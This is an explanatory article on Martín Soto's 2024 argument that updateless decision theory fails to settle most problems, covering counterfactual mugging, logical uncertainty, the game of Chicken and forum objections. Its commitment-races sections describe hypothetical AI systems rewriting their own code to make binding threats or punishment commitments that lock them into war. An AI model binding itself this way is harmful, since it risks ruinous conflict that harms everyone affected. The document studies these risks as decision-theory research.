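# Martín Soto's argument that updatelessness doesn't solve most problems

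## Updateless decision theory and its known difficulties before 2024

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with goals should choose when it is unsure about the world. In most versions, the agent should take account of everything it has learned and then pick the action with the best expected result. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), it should instead find the plan that looked best before it learned anything, and do what that plan prescribes for its current situation. Wei Dai proposed the idea in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, and much of the work on it has appeared there since.

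An agent that keeps to a good plan can make promises and resist threats. Some people who think about advanced AI therefore came to expect that superintelligent agents would be updateless, and so would bargain well and avoid ruinous conflict. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) disputes this. Soto drew on about fifteen years of discussion in which proponents of updateless decision theory (UDT) kept finding cases where it failed.

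An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it learns a given piece of information. A policy specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior and keeps to it whatever it later learns, while an updateful agent chooses each action by the probabilities it holds after learning. An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes, since its policy can include taking an umbrella if it sees rain.

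### Counterfactual Mugging

The standard illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an honest being that predicts people's choices very well. In Soto's version, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. On tails, it pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $450, and a refusal is worth nothing. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails and has a $10,000 prize, which makes the commitment worth $4,950.) But in Nesov's story you learn about the game only after the coin has landed, so you have no chance to sign a contract beforehand. You have already seen heads, and you could have received the $1,000 only if the coin had landed tails.

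The puzzle arises even if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, a policy of paying is worth −50 + 500p and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − p), so paying is better when p is above 55%.

The two best-known decision theories both refuse to pay. Causal decision theory rates an action by its effects, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it is evidence for. Once an agent following either theory has seen heads, it gives no weight to the world where the coin landed tails, so it sees paying only as a loss of $100. Yet if asked early enough, the same agent would gladly bind itself to pay. Soto calls this dynamic instability. In this sense, a theory is dynamically stable if an agent that follows it never gains from being able to bind itself in advance.

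LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential agents differ on when is "early enough" to commit. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy. A causal agent will commit before the scan, because its decision then affects what the copy does. After the scan it refuses, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin. An evidential agent will commit at any time until it learns how the coin fell, as long as it regards its own choice as correlated with the copy's. Either agent may also pay after seeing heads if it takes seriously the possibility that it is the copy.

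Dai's answer, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), was to treat the agent as an algorithm. Other parts of the world, including Omega's prediction, may depend on what that algorithm returns for a given input. The agent therefore considers what would happen if its algorithm returned "pay" on the input "heads", across all the worlds it started out caring about and not just the one it now finds itself in. With Soto's stakes, paying loses $100 in one world and gains $1,000 in another of equal weight, so the agent pays without needing a contract.

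An evidential agent that has observed x picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E(U | a, x). The first form of UDT instead maximises E(U | my algorithm returns a on input x), taking the expectation from the prior without conditioning on x as a fact. Dai soon found a flaw. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it chooses one action at a time, it can settle on $10 because it expects that it would also have chosen $10 after the other result. The corrected form, UDT 1.1, first picks the best policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and then acts on it, so it gets the $20.

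An updateless agent can still act as if it learns from what it observes. In an example from Dai's paper, the agent must predict draws from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy according to its prior is to report the share of red balls left in the urn, as an updateful agent would.

The difference shows when someone else responds to the agent's policy. Say Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, even though doing so would leave her worse off. Under standard game theory, Alice should let it go once Bob has stolen. UDT instead recommends carrying out the threat, provided that Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out such threats, because then she will rarely have to. This result is attractive for Alice, but it hints at a problem when Bob reasons the same way.

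### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle, such as the 10,000th digit of pi, whereas an agent has to see a coin toss to know its result. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with such a digit. Omega now asks for $100 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid out had the digit been odd. One commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would have done had a false piece of arithmetic been true. Even if that objection is set aside, the consequences are odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concluded that an AI would have to keep a "logical prior" from its makers forever, and go on paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) added that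 the agent should still compute the digit if someone offers it a plain bet. The agent therefore needs some way to tell when it should use the digit and when it should ignore it.

Abram Demski offered a workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). Demski starts from a logical inductor, an algorithm that runs a kind of betting market on mathematical statements. The market's prices serve as probabilities and improve the longer it runs. To make a decision at stage n, the agent uses the rough prices from a much earlier stage f(n), for instance log n, to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the much better prices of stage n and returns an action.

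This gets the digit-of-pi mugging right as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). It also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, in which a weak predictor faces an agent powerful enough to simulate it. The predictor puts money in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave behind a smaller sum next to it. An agent that first works out what is in the box will then take everything, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. An agent whose policy was chosen early, by a computation the predictor can follow, takes only the box and gets the money.

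Demski himself called the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". Its success depends on f, which sets when the agent chooses its policy. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are close to nonsense, but if it waits, it may already know the thing it needed to be updateless about. Demski had no principled way to find a point in between and thought it would be surprising if there were one. Richard Ngo later asked whether the agent could choose in stages, with a still earlier process deciding how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages protect against learning too much but make the earliest stage's decisions sillier. He argued that nobody can solve the problem in full generality, because to know in advance which information to use, an agent must either have thought about all of it already or have been lucky in its prior.

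*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with Demski, gives an example in which an agent does better by learning before it chooses a policy. The agent wins $2 if a bit comes up 1, provided that it would have paid $1 had the bit come up 0. It may first peek at an auxiliary bit that matches the main one 75% of the time. Paying regardless is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Peeking, and agreeing to pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1, is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625. The second value holds only if Omega, the predictor, leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it imagines the main bit falling the other way. An agent that knows what the predictor will hold fixed should therefore learn all of it before picking a policy.

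### Two players

The problems so far have had only one decision-maker, but the game of Chicken has two. The drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or yield. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is for the driver named on the left.

| | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

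If the other driver goes straight with probability q, going straight is worth 1 − 11q and yielding is worth −q. Going straight is better only if q is below 10%.

In Chicken, updatelessness makes no difference when both drivers choose at the same time. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, it can matter only where an agent chooses a conditional policy, which specifies what to do for each possible observation. Updatelessness begins to matter in Chicken when one driver can see or work out what the other is determined to do.

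Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, took up this case and was much more pessimistic than two years before. A UDT agent has an advantage over an updateful driver, because it settles on going straight and the other driver sees this and yields, giving payoffs of 1 and −1. It has no such advantage over another UDT agent, since each must fix its policy without first looking at the other's. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Those who hoped UDT agents would cooperate expected them to recognise one another and find a good joint outcome, but Demski knew of no model of that recognition that avoided both special cases and unrealistic assumptions.

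Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other yields, and the drivers have to coordinate on one of them. Most accounts of how players do this rely on repeated play, real or imagined, from which the players learn what to expect. Such learning is updateful, at least about logic. Repetition also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the folk theorem shows that rational players of a repeated game can settle into very bad patterns as well as good ones.

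Soto later quoted Demski's description of UDT as "always trying to win a 'most meta' competition". A UDT agent wants to announce its binding commitments before anyone else, so that everyone has to react to them, but it also wants to know how everyone will react. Two such agents both hurry to decide first, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The hurry is worse because choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, so each agent has less time to solve a harder problem.

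A single agent can coordinate with its other possible selves because they share a prior. Two agents who each set aside what they have learned have no reason to share one. People's beliefs roughly agree because they have long dealt with the same world, but an updateless agent declines to use that experience. Demski presented this argument as an intuition, far short of a proof, and still thought it wise to be updateless about empirical matters such as coins. Being updateless about logic no longer seemed to make sense, though Demski was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

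One commenter objected that if a clever opponent in a game of Chicken turns itself into an agent that never yields, a UDT agent can crash into it on purpose, and that an opponent who foresees the crash will have no reason to change itself this way. Another replied that this requires updatelessness about logic, which nobody knew how to build in general. I think the reply is right, but it leaves open whether somebody might build it.

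### Commitment races

The name "commitment race" comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Kokotajlo considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Whichever agent commits first has the advantage, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

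Whether an agent commits "first" depends mainly on whether it has already learned of, or worked out, the other's commitment when it makes its own, rather than on clock time. An agent can therefore lose the race just by thinking about its opponent for too long, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once".

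The danger is that both sides commit without knowing what the other will do. Suppose two drivers face the payoffs above, and each starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the other will go straight. Committing to go straight then has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, against −0.05 for yielding, so both commit and both get −10. Both calculated correctly, but if they had started at 15%, both would have yielded.

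In Kokotajlo's own example, the agents have better intentions. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

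Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not see this coming, because the incentive to be early pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. Humans seldom fight over such things, but that offers little reassurance about programs, which can bind themselves by changing their code, as no human can. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from that day on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding. Kokotajlo is tentative about how likely any of this is, and the argument assumes that agents can make commitments that others can detect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which also uses the term, notes that the ability to commit can bind agents to cooperation and, when used carefully, generally helps the agent that has it.

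### Dai's list

By September 2023, Dai, the inventor of UDT, was no longer sure that it was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists the problems that were still open, including commitment races and the fact that nobody had made the most obvious kind of logical updatelessness work. Dai writes that game theory in general is more confusing for UDT agents than for agents that use causal decision theory. Dai also asks how to define "what would follow if this algorithm returned that", and how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about such things.

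Another item on the list casts doubt on whether agents would want to be updateless. In its example, a population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The UDT agents cooperate because they expect to meet other UDT agents, while the causal agents defect and do better. One commenter thought this was not a serious objection, because an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choice is tied to theirs. That reply doesn't resolve Dai's worry that a causal agent in such a population has no evident reason to switch to UDT.

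Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, answered that the problems were less open than Dai suggested, and that some of the untidiness is unavoidable. Suppose an ideal decision theory gave a single definite result in every game. Two agents following it would have to do equally well in Chicken, perhaps by letting a shared coin decide who goes straight, which gives each an expected payoff of 0 on the payoffs above. But a rock with "straight" painted on it would get 1 against either of them, because the best response to a player that always goes straight is to swerve. Kosoy argued that priors have a similar limit, since an agent does best in the worlds its prior favours and no prior is best in all of them. Dai replied that it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

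Others were already looking for ways to let an updateless agent revise its prior, an approach called open-minded updatelessness. Soto commented on Dai's post that he and Demski had spent a few months working on a formal theory of logical updatelessness and had run into the problem of commitment races.

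## What Soto argued in February 2024

Soto published *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* on 8 February 2024. The post draws on his work with Demski and on discussions with staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI. Soto believed most of the researchers involved agreed with its message. The argument is informal, without proofs, and has four steps.

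The post sometimes loosely describes updateless agents as "scared" to learn. Two days later, in *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, Soto gave a more exact definition, in which an agent updates on a fact if some of its actions would have been different had the fact been different. An agent can therefore know a fact without updating on it, and the question is which facts its actions should depend on.

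### 1. The same fact can help an agent and hurt it

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and a quiz show will pay it $10 for the right answer. Guessing is worth $5 on average, and computing the digit is worth $10. Now suppose Omega also plays Counterfactual Mugging with this digit, and asks for the $100 if it is even. A policy of paying is worth $450, as with the coin, but an agent that lets its decision depend on the digit will refuse, so it can expect nothing. By updating, the agent loses what Soto calls "strategicness", the advantage it keeps by not letting its action depend on certain information.

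A standard result in decision theory, which I. J. Good published in 1967, is that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, a) be the expected payoff of act a when an experiment gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that chooses without looking must take the same act whatever the result, so its expected payoff is at most max_a Σ_k g(k, a). An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result, which gives Σ_k max_a g(k, a). The second value is never smaller than the first, because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of a sum. In the quiz, the two values are $5 and $10.

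The proof assumes that looking changes only what the agent knows. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. A related condition, act–state independence, requires that the agent's choice not change how likely the states of the world are. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* calls this "the first thing to go in the theory of games", because other players respond to what they expect you to do. Omega also breaks the condition, because whether $1,000 is waiting if the digit is odd depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. The agent therefore can't pick the best act for each result separately.

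Skyrms also describes an agent that would turn down free information. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. If the experimenter offers a look inside the box before the choice, an evidential decision theorist refuses. It knows that after looking it would take the $1,000 as well as the box, whatever it saw, and taking both would be evidence that the box is empty.

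Anyone who thinks the agent should pay Omega has to accept that updating can have a downside. Soto claims that updating on any fact has one, which is less clear. Updating on the digit has a downside only because somebody has tied a payoff to what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

### 2. Chicken has the same structure

Soto agrees that almost nobody will meet Omega, but argues that bargaining produces the same conflict. In Chicken, a driver could wait to see what the other does and go straight only if the other yields. This driver never crashes, but anyone who learns of the policy will go straight, even if they were wary at first. With the payoffs used earlier, the waiting driver then gets −1 and the other gets 1. If the waiting driver had visibly committed to going straight, the other might have yielded.

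Economists know results of this kind well. In an example by Martin Osborne that Wheeler retells, Player 1 chooses between a safe move worth 1 and a risky move worth 2 if Player 2 plays L, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 could also play M or R, and a coin toss determines which of these gives Player 2 more than L and which gives nothing. If Player 2 can't see the coin, L is the best choice, so Player 1 makes the risky move and both get 2. If Player 1 knows that Player 2 has seen the coin, Player 1 expects M or R and makes the safe move, and Player 2 gets at most 1.5. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general conditions under which a player gains from having less information, and others under which every player gains when all of them have less.

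Seeing the coin wouldn't harm Player 2 if it could credibly promise to play L anyway. An updateless agent is supposed to be able to make such a promise, so the example so far favours updatelessness. Problems arise when both sides try to commit themselves.

Soto adds that merely thinking about the other driver counts as learning, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races. It amounts to running a very rough simulation of that driver, and even working through the game's basic incentives reveals something.

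Chicken is only partly like the mugging, though. Omega follows a fixed and known rule, so the agent can calculate in advance what it gains by ignoring the digit. In Chicken, the other driver is also choosing a policy, and the value of ignoring that driver's move depends on that policy. If the other driver has already committed to going straight, an agent that ignores this and goes straight too gets −10 instead of −1.

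### 3. Learning everything first does not help

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on, because that decision either depends on the facts or it doesn't. If it does, the facts have already influenced the action, and others can exploit that. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless about the facts and gets no benefit from having learned them.

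Suppose a driver learns that the other has committed to going straight and must decide whether to use this knowledge. At that point, using it is worth −1 and ignoring it is worth −10. A driver who cares about the difference will use it, and an opponent who foresaw this had good reason to commit. A driver with a standing rule to ignore such news will crash. The rule may still have been good if it deterred enough other opponents, but the driver had to adopt it before hearing the news.

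This argument doesn't stop an agent from using a fact in one situation and ignoring it in another, as Soto acknowledges in a footnote. If the agent knows that the digit will matter only on the quiz show and in the mugging, it can commit to compute the digit for the quiz, forget it afterwards, and pay Omega regardless. An agent that will face both can expect the following:

| Policy | Quiz | Mugging | Total |
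|---|---|---|---|
| Use the digit in both | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Use it in neither | $5 | $450 | $455 |
| Use it only in the quiz | $10 | $450 | $460 |

The conflict disappears because the agent can foresee where the digit will matter. Soto argues that the obstacle for a single agent is that it usually lacks this foresight. It doesn't know which situations it will face, how a given fact will help in them, or even which facts there are to learn. Chicken is harder because knowing the other driver's move is both useful and dangerous in the same decision, so the agent can't sort the two uses into separate situations.

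Soto considers several proposed solutions and finds that none succeeds. Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, needs a prior over how computations affect one another, so an agent using it can still join a commitment race if that prior favours committing without further thought. A researcher who writes as Diffractor had promising unpublished results on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, but they assume the world contains few "information traps", meaning facts that are harmful to learn. Daniel Herrmann would drop talk of counterfactuals and be fully updateful, which gives up strategicness altogether. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness is a way to look for good partial commitments but doesn't resolve the conflict.

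### 4. What to update on is a free parameter

If an agent has to decide which facts to depend on before it learns them, it can base that decision only on its prior. Soto therefore calls the choice of what to update on a "free parameter", which two agents can set differently even if both follow updateless decision theory perfectly.

In Chicken, whether a driver should commit early depends on how likely it thinks the other driver is to yield. Suppose it can commit now to going straight, or wait. It thinks the other driver will yield to its commitment with probability p and will otherwise crash into it, and that if it waits, the other will commit first and leave it with −1. Committing is then worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, which exceeds −1 when p is above 9/11, or about 82%.

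At p = 0.9, committing is worth −0.1, so the driver commits. At p = 0.7, it is worth −2.3, so the driver waits. If these two meet, the driver at 0.9 gets 1 and the driver at 0.7 gets −1. But two drivers at 0.9 both commit, crash, and get −10 each. Both followed the instruction to choose the policy that was best by their own prior, but they could not have learned from it that 0.9 was too high.

Whether the drivers commit depends as much on the −1 as on p. If they expected 0 from waiting, perhaps because they thought cautious drivers usually both yield, the threshold would rise to 10/11, or about 91%, and neither would commit. They crash only if each believes that the other will probably give in and that waiting means losing. Soto admits that it is unclear how common such priors are, and he sees some reason to expect most strategic thinking to be safe. But he worries that an agent may notice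 the race early, while it still has wild opinions about important matters.

### The formal work behind the post

Soto lists a 2023 technical report he wrote with Demski and Alex Appel, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. Like Demski's policy selection, it uses logical inductors, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016). These let Soto and Demski model an agent that keeps learning mathematics, whereas functional decision theory starts from a single fixed prior.

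One commenter describes the report's model as an ecosystem of participants that together optimise a data structure for making decisions. The comments also mention two of the report's desiderata, "no existential regret" and a "tiling" result, which formalises the idea of an agent that needs no commitments. Agents tile when they keep their properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) later sketched basic tiling results while studying several versions of UDT. According to Soto, the 2023 project had some ideas for reconciling learning with strategicness, but its framework only made the conflict look more fundamental.

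*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* addresses a difficulty that Soto and Demski had approached differently. If an agent defers to its early beliefs, those beliefs must cover questions that it hadn't thought of at the time. A standard logical inductor can't answer one question in isolation, because its probabilities all depend on one another. The proposed remedy is to allow more time for computing early beliefs about longer questions, roughly in proportion to their length. The question of what the trillionth digit of pi is can be stated briefly, so the agent has no time to compute the answer and pays Omega. If Omega bets on whether 206892346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. This is a plausible limit on how much arithmetic should go into the early beliefs, though somebody still has to choose it.

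*The lattice of partial updatelessness* sets out the options more abstractly. Suppose an agent might learn three facts, A, B and C. It can choose any subset of them and commit not to update on it, which gives eight possible commitments. An agent that ignores none is completely updateful, and one that ignores all three is completely updateless. An agent that ignores only A is more updateful than one that ignores A and B. But an agent that ignores only A can't be ranked against one that ignores only B, since each uses a fact that the other ignores. Nine of the 28 pairs of commitments can't be ranked. Asking how updateless an agent should be is therefore misleading, because it assumes that the options lie on a single scale.

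In reality there are infinitely many facts, and an agent has never thought of most of them. So it can only commit to a program that decides which facts to accept, without knowing everything the program will do. The program might reject every statement that contains a certain word, or it might run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each fact. The copy is harder to predict, and a harmful fact might do its damage as soon as the copy notices it. The agent learns something even by working out what a program would accept. Soto doubted that more formalism of this kind would help much in choosing a commitment.

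In a short note on the forum, Soto describes a compromise called "slow-learning policy selection", which seems closer to what real agents do. A small agent with little computing time recommends policies for a big agent to follow far into the future. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. If it recommends paying in Counterfactual Mugging, the big agent will keep paying for a long time, until the small agent changes its recommendation.

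Demski's policy selection already works this way if the early stage f(n) grows with n. With f(n) = log n, a digit that takes until stage 100 to compute isn't available to the early stage until n is about 10^43. Soto thinks that any problem this method fails to solve is unsolvable in principle, because it requires the full benefits of updating and not updating at once. A commenter replied that the big agent can know the facts all along, as long as it doesn't use them to choose its policy. On this view, the delay is useful because it keeps the reasoning simple enough for others to follow, though someone still has to decide how slowly the small agent should learn.

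### What this means for superintelligences

Soto worries mainly that updateless superintelligences would act on beliefs that were wrong when they froze them. Such an agent does well where its prior was accurate, but may act very foolishly elsewhere. It never knows enough to stop learning, because there are always more facts to discover and it can't easily tell in advance which will be harmful. An agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds knows too little to bind itself forever. People today know more, but perhaps still very little compared with what would matter between superintelligences.

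Greater intelligence may not help much. The value of most commitments depends on how other superintelligences will react, and as an agent learns more game theory, the agents it has to deal with become more complex too. Soto allows that superintelligences might find reliable signs that some kinds of thinking are safe, and might notice them before getting stuck. If a young AI were about to make a naive commitment, people could also have it learn something they already believe to be safe, such as safe Pareto improvements, which change how a conflict plays out without leaving any party worse off.

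Whether or not updatelessness is wise, Soto suggests a reason to doubt that training or competition will produce updateless agents. An agent that commits based on its prior is making a risky bet, while an updateful agent can avoid conflict by responding to what others have done. Soto compares this to gambling, where people who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule that limits each stake to a fraction of one's wealth, outlast those who maximise expected wealth. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, maximising expected wealth means staking everything each time, and only 0.6% of gamblers who do this have any money left after ten rounds. A Kelly bettor stakes 20% of current wealth each time and never loses it all.

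How well the analogy holds depends on whether a crash is fatal. Suppose 90% of opponents yield to a commitment, and all opponents exploit an agent that waits. An agent that always commits averages −0.1 per game and an agent that always waits gets −1, so committing is better as long as the agent can survive crashes. If a single crash destroys it, an agent that always commits has a 65% chance of being destroyed within ten games.

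Soto also raises the opposing consideration that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to those who exploit them. Soto leaves open which effect would dominate in AI training, in dealings between agents on Earth, or across galaxies, and suggests that a superintelligence's decision theory could depend largely on the path its training happened to take. If superintelligences did make strong updateless commitments, Soto thinks this would probably be bad news, because it would complicate their dealings with one another.

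Soto ends the post by saying that it is "certainly not looking very likely (> 80%)" that most superintelligences will converge on the same neatly specified level of updatelessness, or that this level will be high. Soto says the same of the claims that they can all step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance for acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other), and that in their causal interactions they can easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes (where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse) and avoid commitment races. Soto's own rough estimate is "unlikely (< 50%)".

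It is unclear whether these figures apply to each of the four claims or to all of them together. The difference is large, since four independent claims with an 80% chance each have only a 41% chance of all being true. In a later comment, Soto seems to treat the claims separately. A reader had asked about logical handshakes, in which agents carry out a joint plan once each is confident that the others will do their part. Soto replied that, in causal interactions, these might be among the most likely items on the list, but gave no separate number for them.

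## Objections on the forum and Soto's answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and invented timeless decision theory, objected to Soto's picture of an updateless agent that is afraid to learn. In his view, updatelessness makes information harmless. An updateless agent reacts to news in the way its past self would have wanted, so a new fact can't turn it against that past self, or against the versions of itself that would have seen something different. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it for knowing things, even though that other agent lost out by doing so.

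Soto agreed, and admitted that the "scared" agent was a caricature. Agents must still decide in advance which actions may depend on which facts, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto compared them to bargainers with different ideas of a fair split, who may fail to reach a deal even though each follows its own rule correctly. The correction doesn't undermine his argument, because a driver who crashes in Chicken may know that the other driver is going straight.

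Soto also shares the intuition behind the objection. If an agent only wants to maximise expected value according to a given prior, it should be updateless. But he thinks updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors", beliefs that lead an agent to reject the learning that would correct them. He asked Yudkowsky for arguments that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate, and the exchange ended there.

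In a further comment, Soto used an analogy to argue that greater intelligence might not help. We can reasonably expect a superintelligence to manage tasks of fixed difficulty that seem impossible to us, just as a program can beat any human at Go. But beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching a Pareto-optimal bargain is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents can find both more reliable ways to cooperate and cleverer ways to take a bit more than their share. They will coordinate easily only if their skill at cooperating grows much faster than their skill at cheating, which is an extra assumption. The analogy somewhat overstates the difficulty of bargaining, though, because Go is zero-sum, while both drivers in Chicken want to avoid a crash.

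Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's administrators, curated the post. He thought much of the future's value probably depends on how much better systems get at coordinating as they get smarter. He didn't agree with everything in the post, and like Yudkowsky he found some of its descriptions of updatelessness slightly off. Soto replied that he'd had the correct version in mind and perhaps should have stressed it more.

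### What "dynamic stability" means

Sylvester Kollin pointed out that philosophers use "dynamic consistency", a term similar to Soto's, to mean something else. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan, starts to follow it and then abandons it. Sophisticated choice, which Kollin describes as the standard philosophical theory of choice over time, avoids this by working backwards. The agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and only makes plans it will carry out. A sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay after seeing heads, so it never plans to pay. It is therefore dynamically consistent, even though it ends up without the $1,000.

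Wei Dai thought that Soto meant something different, and that the phrase "want to commit" in the post's explanation of instability was perhaps too vague. A sophisticated agent might not want to commit to paying if it knows that it won't follow through. Dai suggested asking instead whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep its current one, and provisionally called this clearer test "self-endorsement". Sophisticated choice seems to fail it. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent expects $0 from the game, but it would expect $450 if it turned itself into an agent that pays. Dai was clarifying a definition and did not say whether Soto's thesis was right.

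Soto confirmed that he meant not needing commitments: a stable theory always acts like its "resolute" version, which can bind itself to a policy.

Kollin connected Dai's test to existing work in philosophy. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits an agent to use it. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that this counts against them. Kollin had been thinking about how to extend the test to theories of choice over time. The answers weren't obvious, but Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself.

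Kollin then asked whether instability is a fault. If a theory is by definition stable when an agent following it acts as if it could bind itself, then calling a theory unstable is a criticism only if agents ought to act that way. Soto did not answer this in the thread.

A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* had quoted a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit that bears on Kollin's question. Parfit imagines that you and I share a desert island, and neither of us can hide our intentions. You always carry out your threats, and you force me to work for you by threatening to blow up the island. It is rational for me to make myself always ignore threats, because you would then have no reason to make any. But one day you forget that I have changed, and threaten to blow us up unless I hand over a coconut. I refuse, and we both die. Parfit concludes that changing myself was rational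 but refusing was not. By the same reasoning, an agent that would have rewritten itself to pay Omega might still be right to refuse once it has seen heads.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, adds that people may confuse intending to do something with being committed to it. Someone who acts against their present judgement to get the benefits of a commitment may not get those benefits, since they could have decided otherwise. If Kollin, Parfit and DiGiovanni are right to doubt that instability is a fault, agents have less reason to become updateless. That would not weaken Soto's thesis, because he already doubts that most superintelligences will be highly updateless.

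### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another commenter thought the natural rule was for an agent to update on everything it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega when a coin lands heads, but not when a digit of pi turns out to be even. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should end reasonably. It could also still cooperate in the Newcomb-like situations that come up in real life. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose out when Omega uses digits of pi, because such offers should be rare. If they became common, the agent could bind itself some other way, such as by building another agent to act for it.

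The first of Soto's two replies was that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, as W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. For instance, an agent that reads a digit of pi off a calculator's screen both observes the world and learns some mathematics. The commenter disagreed, because one can specify the channel through which an agent's observations arrive and count everything it calculates internally as computation. Soto didn't rely heavily on this point, and was willing to assume that all the superintelligences that matter would classify information the same way.

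His second reply was that some agents might not follow the rule. Soto would give up the apparent advantages of ignoring what he computes if he were very sure that everyone else would too. But superintelligences might start with quite different priors and make commitments before their beliefs had time to converge. They also can't settle the matter by appealing to the correct decision theory, because they may disagree about which one is correct. Soto still thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

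The commenter didn't see why it would matter if a few agents were updateless about logic, and asked for a realistic bargaining example where this is useful. The post's discussion of bargaining had seemed to show such agents making terrible decisions. Soto replied that he was short of time and might come back after they had talked in person, and the thread contains no example.

Chicken between computer programs gives a partial answer. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to drive for them, and each program can read the other's code. If Alice's program updates on everything it computes, it is in the same position as a driver who waits, and Bob can exploit it by writing a program that always goes straight. Alice then gets −1, whereas a fair coin toss to decide who goes straight would have given her an expected payoff of 0. She could have done better with a program that doesn't always yield.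 But the commenter wanted a realistic example, and real bargainers can rarely read each other so well.

### Punishing bullies

In a long exchange with Soto, a commenter argued that information should never hurt a well-designed agent, because whatever the agent learns, it can still do what it would have done without knowing it. If it calculates that learning some fact would leave it worse off, it has found a flaw in its policy and can correct it. On this view, commitment races happen only to agents that mishandle what they learn about each other.

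Soto replied that copying the ignorant self's decision is only as good as the decision itself. An updateless agent can't later change its mind about how best to respond to new information.

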